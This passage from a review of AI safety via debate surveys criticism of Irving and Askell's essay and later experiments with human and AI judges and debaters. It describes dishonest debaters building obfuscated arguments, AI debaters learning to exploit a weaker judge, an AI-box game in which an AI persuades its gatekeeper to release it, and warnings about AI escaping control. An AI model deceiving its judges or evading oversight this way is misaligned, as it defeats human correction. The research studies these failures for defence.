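Later researchers accept part of this criticism. AISI classes the essay's questions as cognitive science, and none of its eight problems is about what to do when groups hold different values. But Voudouris and colleagues make plural and contested values one of their five bottlenecks. In the workshop proposal, they add that values vary greatly across cultures and change over time, and that talking to AI systems may change them, and they include anthropologists in the intended audience. If AI systems influence the values of the people who judge them, a developer cannot treat today's judgements as a fixed target, and a laboratory study of a single debate would not detect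 the change.

### Whether results with people carry over to AI

Another online commenter saw a precedent for the essay's experiments in a game devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He wanted to show that a whole class of safety measures was inadequate, and even one success would be strong evidence of that. Irving and Askell have a more demanding aim because they want to compare many debate formats and keep the best. The commenter doubted that the ranking would still hold for advanced AI systems, which will probably have a very different mix of abilities from people.

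In cross-examination, one side of a debate questions separate copies of the other and quotes any inconsistent replies. UK AISI wants researchers to test this rule with people but warns that human debates cannot fully reproduce it, because it requires snapshots of a debater's state of mind. Human-only debate could therefore underrate cross-examination, which suits AI particularly well.

Irving and Askell share some of this worry, but they reply that the judges will be human in both cases. This is a good defence of findings about judges, such as which kinds of statement they tend to misread. It is a weaker defence of findings about which format makes lying hardest, since those depend on the liar. The commenter conceded that a ranking from human experiments is better than none, as long as tests with real AI systems can safely settle what remains uncertain.

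The commenter wished that Irving and Askell had explained why such tests would be safe to run and rely on. If the tests are not safe, researchers have to rule out many more designs in advance. Strong theory might do that, with human experiments as an additional check. Resolution adopted a similar approach seven years later. The danger is plausible. AISI warns in its agenda that by the time AI systems can do alignment research on their own, they may be able to cause catastrophic harm or escape human control, and that misaligned ones may choose to.

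Language models can now argue in ordinary English, so developers can reduce the risk by testing weaker systems first. The results then have to carry over to stronger ones. That is probably a smaller step than going from people to AI, but a stronger system may still win with a lie that the weaker one missed.

The commenter also disagreed that inaction is "hopefully safe", without giving reasons. One reason to doubt it is competition between developers. If a cautious system declines to act while other developers' systems keep acting, the outcome is not the world without powerful AI that Irving and Askell used as their comparison.

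### Whether the field has work for social scientists

The essay's title can mislead social scientists who are thinking of changing careers, according to *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time when Irving was still at DeepMind. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational cognitive science, liked the essay but read it as a description of one new and very specific job, for someone with a doctorate or similar experience who had run many experiments on people, could program, and could work with machine-learning researchers. An economist with a master's degree and no programming experience would not qualify, and the author guessed that zero to two such positions opened each year.

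Even the rare openings might not look like social science. One applicant for a job running human experiments at DeepMind told the author that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms rather than research on human subjects. The author also found the work unappealing, because experiments that imitate an AI training method are not really about understanding people. Irving and Askell would not dispute that, since they called their aim engineering. The author recommends technical safety research, governance, operations or community building instead.

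The essay's title is about what AI safety needs, not what employers were offering, so a shortage of jobs may only show that AI companies were neglecting the problem. But this does not help a reader who took the title as career advice. The estimate of zero to two was a guess by the post's author, who described the post as "a bit of a hot take".

Demand for social scientists has grown since then, though mostly for other work. Farrell, Gopnik and Evans write that many have left universities and traditional research institutes for AI firms, as the US government cut funding for their disciplines and private money for some AI work soared. According to a job advertisement on AI Safety Careers with a June 2026 deadline, AISI's Human Influence team uses computational social science to study how AI systems persuade, manipulate and advise people. This work overlaps with the essay's concern about judges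 whom a debater can exploit, but it is not a programme to find or train good judges. By October 2026, the team's opening in UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* was for an engineering lead.

The essay also found readers outside the jobs it helped to create. Legal scholars cite it, as do Sloane and Moss and the cognitive scientists at AISI. *Law Informs Code* (2022) proposes using feedback from lawyers to teach AI systems legal argument and interpretation. The United States has more than 1.3 million lawyers, who would be a large pool of people practiced in weighing two sides of a case, the skill Irving and Askell hoped to find in superjudges. Most of this work takes up the essay's general message that alignment needs knowledge about people, but only AISI's agenda includes further experiments in which people play the AI debaters.

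The largest sum connected with either author's later work is a $160 million grant to Resolution from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), Resolution invites applications from theorists, empiricists, engineers and operators, but does not mention social scientists.

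## What experiments with human judges have found since

Since 2019, researchers have tested debate with human judges, using both human and AI debaters. The later results are better than the early ones, but none of the debaters had trained at length against the people judging them.

### Whether people judge well enough

Two experiments in 2022 found no benefit from debate. One, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used multiple-choice questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. Fourteen paid writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three quotations from the story. Then 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to consult the story. The workers did best when they saw only the quotations, without the arguments. The writers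 had worked separately, so they did not respond to each other's arguments.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added rebuttals, allowed five minutes per judgement and kept only the better half of 32 judges from a pilot. These judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with quotations alone, not a significant difference. The threshold model predicts that debate will make weak judges worse, so a result this close to zero doesn't show whether people are above or below the threshold. Judges who can look things up in the story also need debaters less.

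In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies.

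This was the first good evidence that people can be above the threshold on a realistic task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, since few real advisers are wrong half the time. The stories were also fictional, so judges had no prior opinions for a liar to exploit.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges who did have opinions. Half of their 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The researchers screened fact-checked claims about the disease against six of the essay's nine criteria, then had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debate them. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate. The sceptics also gained five from consultancy, so debate's advantage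 over consultancy in that group could be due to chance. In the published version, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues report an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points.

Consultancy did the most damage to judges who started with the correct answer. When a single consultant argued against that answer, judges with mainstream views kept it only 39.5% of the time. Even so, strong beliefs did not push judges below the threshold in this experiment.

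In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of these judges held a false general belief about their topic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, without knowing what the judge believed. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

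The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. Debate thus corrected many mistaken judges without making the group clearly better than chance, and its final lead over consultancy is too small to be conclusive in groups of this size. The improvement still matters for the threshold model, because if debate can help judges who start below 50% accuracy, the threshold is not simply 50% accuracy before the debate. In Condorcet's theorem, the threshold for votes is 50%.

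Some AI judges did show the pattern that the threshold model predicts. Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. But debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in both cases, and a model told to believe something false may only be acting as if it does.

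In practice, people who supervise an AI system often know which answer it prefers and that it is usually right, so they have to do better than trusting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, along with a chatbot that got 75% of them right by itself. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning the chatbot, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both sides. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but they helped on questions the chatbot got wrong.

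In a second experiment, 106 people spent up to 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing an AI system's answer. Those who also received AI-written research advice were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Both groups became more confident in the system's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar problem in a much larger study of 416 raters and 3,957 items, which included deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans. Panels of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The panels were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0%.

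When the raters then saw the model's three best answers with reasons, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a second method, which resembled amplification, an AI system split up the task, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions the model had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the changes.

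Neither Recchia's nor Shi's team tested a full debate, but their results show why average accuracy is a poor guide to the threshold. Help from an AI system can make people more accurate when the system is right and less accurate when it is wrong, which is when oversight is needed. To find the threshold for debate, experimenters would have to train debaters against judges of differing ability and see which judges make more errors as training proceeds, and none of these studies did that with human judges.

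### Better judges or better rules

Irving and Askell put much of their hope in finding and training good judges, but Irving's own team at OpenAI soon decided to work on the rules of debate instead. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's experiments in the second half of 2019, which began much as the essay had proposed. Two people debated in short written statements, and the team planned to show the transcripts to crowd workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had not read a debate. The team worried that crowd workers would rush, so it switched to more careful judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

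The team settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, but a liar can use the bubble to make a wrong answer sound plausible. Liars also dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the debate away from weak points in their case.

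Barnes and colleagues concluded that the debate rules had to give honesty an advantage. They stopped making statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to reach the correct verdict more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes for each. A target this high is quick to check, since judges who are right 60% of the time have less than a 1% chance of getting ten verdicts in a row right. The researchers now debated mostly among themselves, and when a debate failed, they looked for the reason, changed the rules and tried again. This was much faster, but it taught them more about how debates fail than about how often they do.

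Under the first new rule, each side supported its answer with a few short claims, the other side objected, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute, as in the game of counting primes. But the liar could then exploit vague wording. A debater who had written that the ice "takes up less room" could later claim to have meant the ice alone or the ice with its bubble, depending on the objection.

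The team introduced cross-examination to stop this. The honest debater questions a copy of the liar from the moment just after the vague statement. That copy does not know how it will be attacked, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting another copy. In experiments with people, the team used two debaters on each side in place of copies. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and in theory it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

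Dishonest debaters then found a way around the improved rules. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call the problem "obfuscated arguments". These are long arguments that both debaters know are flawed, although neither can find the flaw. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater who denies that these factors exist picks some number *X* and claims that there are none below *X* and none above *X*. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor.

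Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, since the honest side could explain why the factors are hard to find. But they believe a liar can build a less obvious version for every physics question they studied. The liar chooses a useful supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true, supports it with another such claim, and continues. After many steps, the argument probably contains an error, but not even the liar knows where. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks a random step will miss it 99.9% of the time. An honest argument can look the same to the judge, with a liar insisting that it must contain an error somewhere.

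Better judges would not solve this problem, because the honest debater cannot show them the error. Theorists already knew that debate could fail when perfect play is too hard to compute. The experiments showed that people can create such situations fairly easily in ordinary language. Irving and Askell had hoped for informative failures of this kind, but this one led the team away from their method. Barnes and Christiano thought that machine-learning experiments or theory were better ways to study the remaining options.

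Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, returned to the judges' own mistakes and asked whether the rules could tolerate them. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a test *R* that marks every possible question *x* with 1 if he rejects the human answer and 0 if he accepts it. Whenever the debate reaches a question he has rejected, he may replace the human answer with his own. His test has to satisfy

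Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ *ε*,

where *x* is drawn at random from some distribution of questions, *μ*.

Suppose *ε* is 1% and there are 10,000 equally likely questions, so Bob may reject 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob rejects it and wins. If she has 101 arguments, each sufficient by itself and resting on a different question, he cannot reject them all. With perfect play, Alice wins only if her case would survive any permitted set of human errors.

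The weakness is in the choice of *μ*. People might be right about 99% of the questions they usually meet but wrong about every question in a particular debate, because a debater has steered it towards the other 1%. Training would reward a dishonest debater for doing this. Developers can see which questions the trained debaters raise, but they can't learn from this how often people answer those questions correctly.

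Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could set *ε* by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide an estimate if *μ* is known, though he admitted *μ* is hard to know. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the system can tolerate, and people may well make more errors than that.

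*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a related approach to the case where a person checks one model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be measured for each application, so rules of this kind still require experiments on people.

There is much less evidence on better judges. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges judged 36 debates between them and were right every time. If they judged 18 each, an average judge would have about a 4% chance of getting all 18 right, so one or two perfect records among 19 people could be luck. Recchia and colleagues found that tests of numeracy and logic predicted accuracy only weakly, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.15. A third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from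 judges who stopped after one round or right after changing their minds. Requiring judges to wait another round might prevent some of these errors.

Carro and colleagues had more success with groups. When they weighted votes by each judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in their experiment. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. These results support the AI Security Institute's interest in weighting confident raters more heavily, but not the hope that discussion corrects shared mistakes.

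### Human stand-ins and AI debaters

The best test of the essay's central idea, using people in place of AI debaters, comes from the QuALITY reading task. Michael and colleagues also ran the task with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the debaters and consultant. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated it with the newer GPT-4-Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. All the judges in the results below were human.

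| Debaters or consultant | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

GPT-4 was worse than human consultants at persuading judges of a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a human did. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time. GPT-4 also used the story poorly, quoting about a third as much new text per round of debate as the human debaters did.

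Khan and colleagues had the model write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another AI model rated most persuasive. Debate then beat consultancy by ten points, the same margin as with human debaters. The 2023 experiments with human debaters were therefore a better guide to how AI debaters would perform in 2024 than the 2023 experiments with AI debaters were. The exact match is partly luck, since Khan's 21 judges were trained and selected and the two teams used different questions and procedures.

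Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with skilled people than with GPT-4 in debates, but worse in consultancies. Khan and colleagues later saw the same pattern with AI judges, whose verdicts became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive but less accurate as consultants did. This is some of the best evidence for the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. However, it comes from a task in which the judge can trust every verified quotation, and from models trained to be honest.

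Khan's judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, although the P and BPP debate had suggested that judges should be able to ask questions. The reading questions were probably easier to understand than the one about complexity classes, so Khan's judges may have had less need to question the debaters.

AI systems can now argue in ordinary English, which removes the original reason for using human debaters. AI debaters also avoid several problems that worried Irving and Askell. They have no human tells, they are not in short supply, and experimenters can match the skill of the two sides by using the same model for both. Cross-examination is easier too, because a developer can copy a model exactly.

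Human debaters are still useful for arguing false positions. A model trained to be honest may argue badly for a falsehood, as GPT-4 did, which makes the judges look better than they are. A person paid to win has no such training. People can also try out a new rule immediately, before anyone has trained a model to follow it.

This worry remains even with more persuasive AI debaters. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to argue but did not train it to win, so their experiment could not reveal lies that a model would learn to tell only through training. They cite work from 2026 in which a weaker AI model judged debates about mathematics during training. The debaters became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge.

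The case for human judges has held up better than the case for human debaters. Researchers now often use AI models as judges, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate mainly as a way to label answers for training rather than as help for people. But results from AI judges are an unreliable guide to how much the same debates would help a person. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant.
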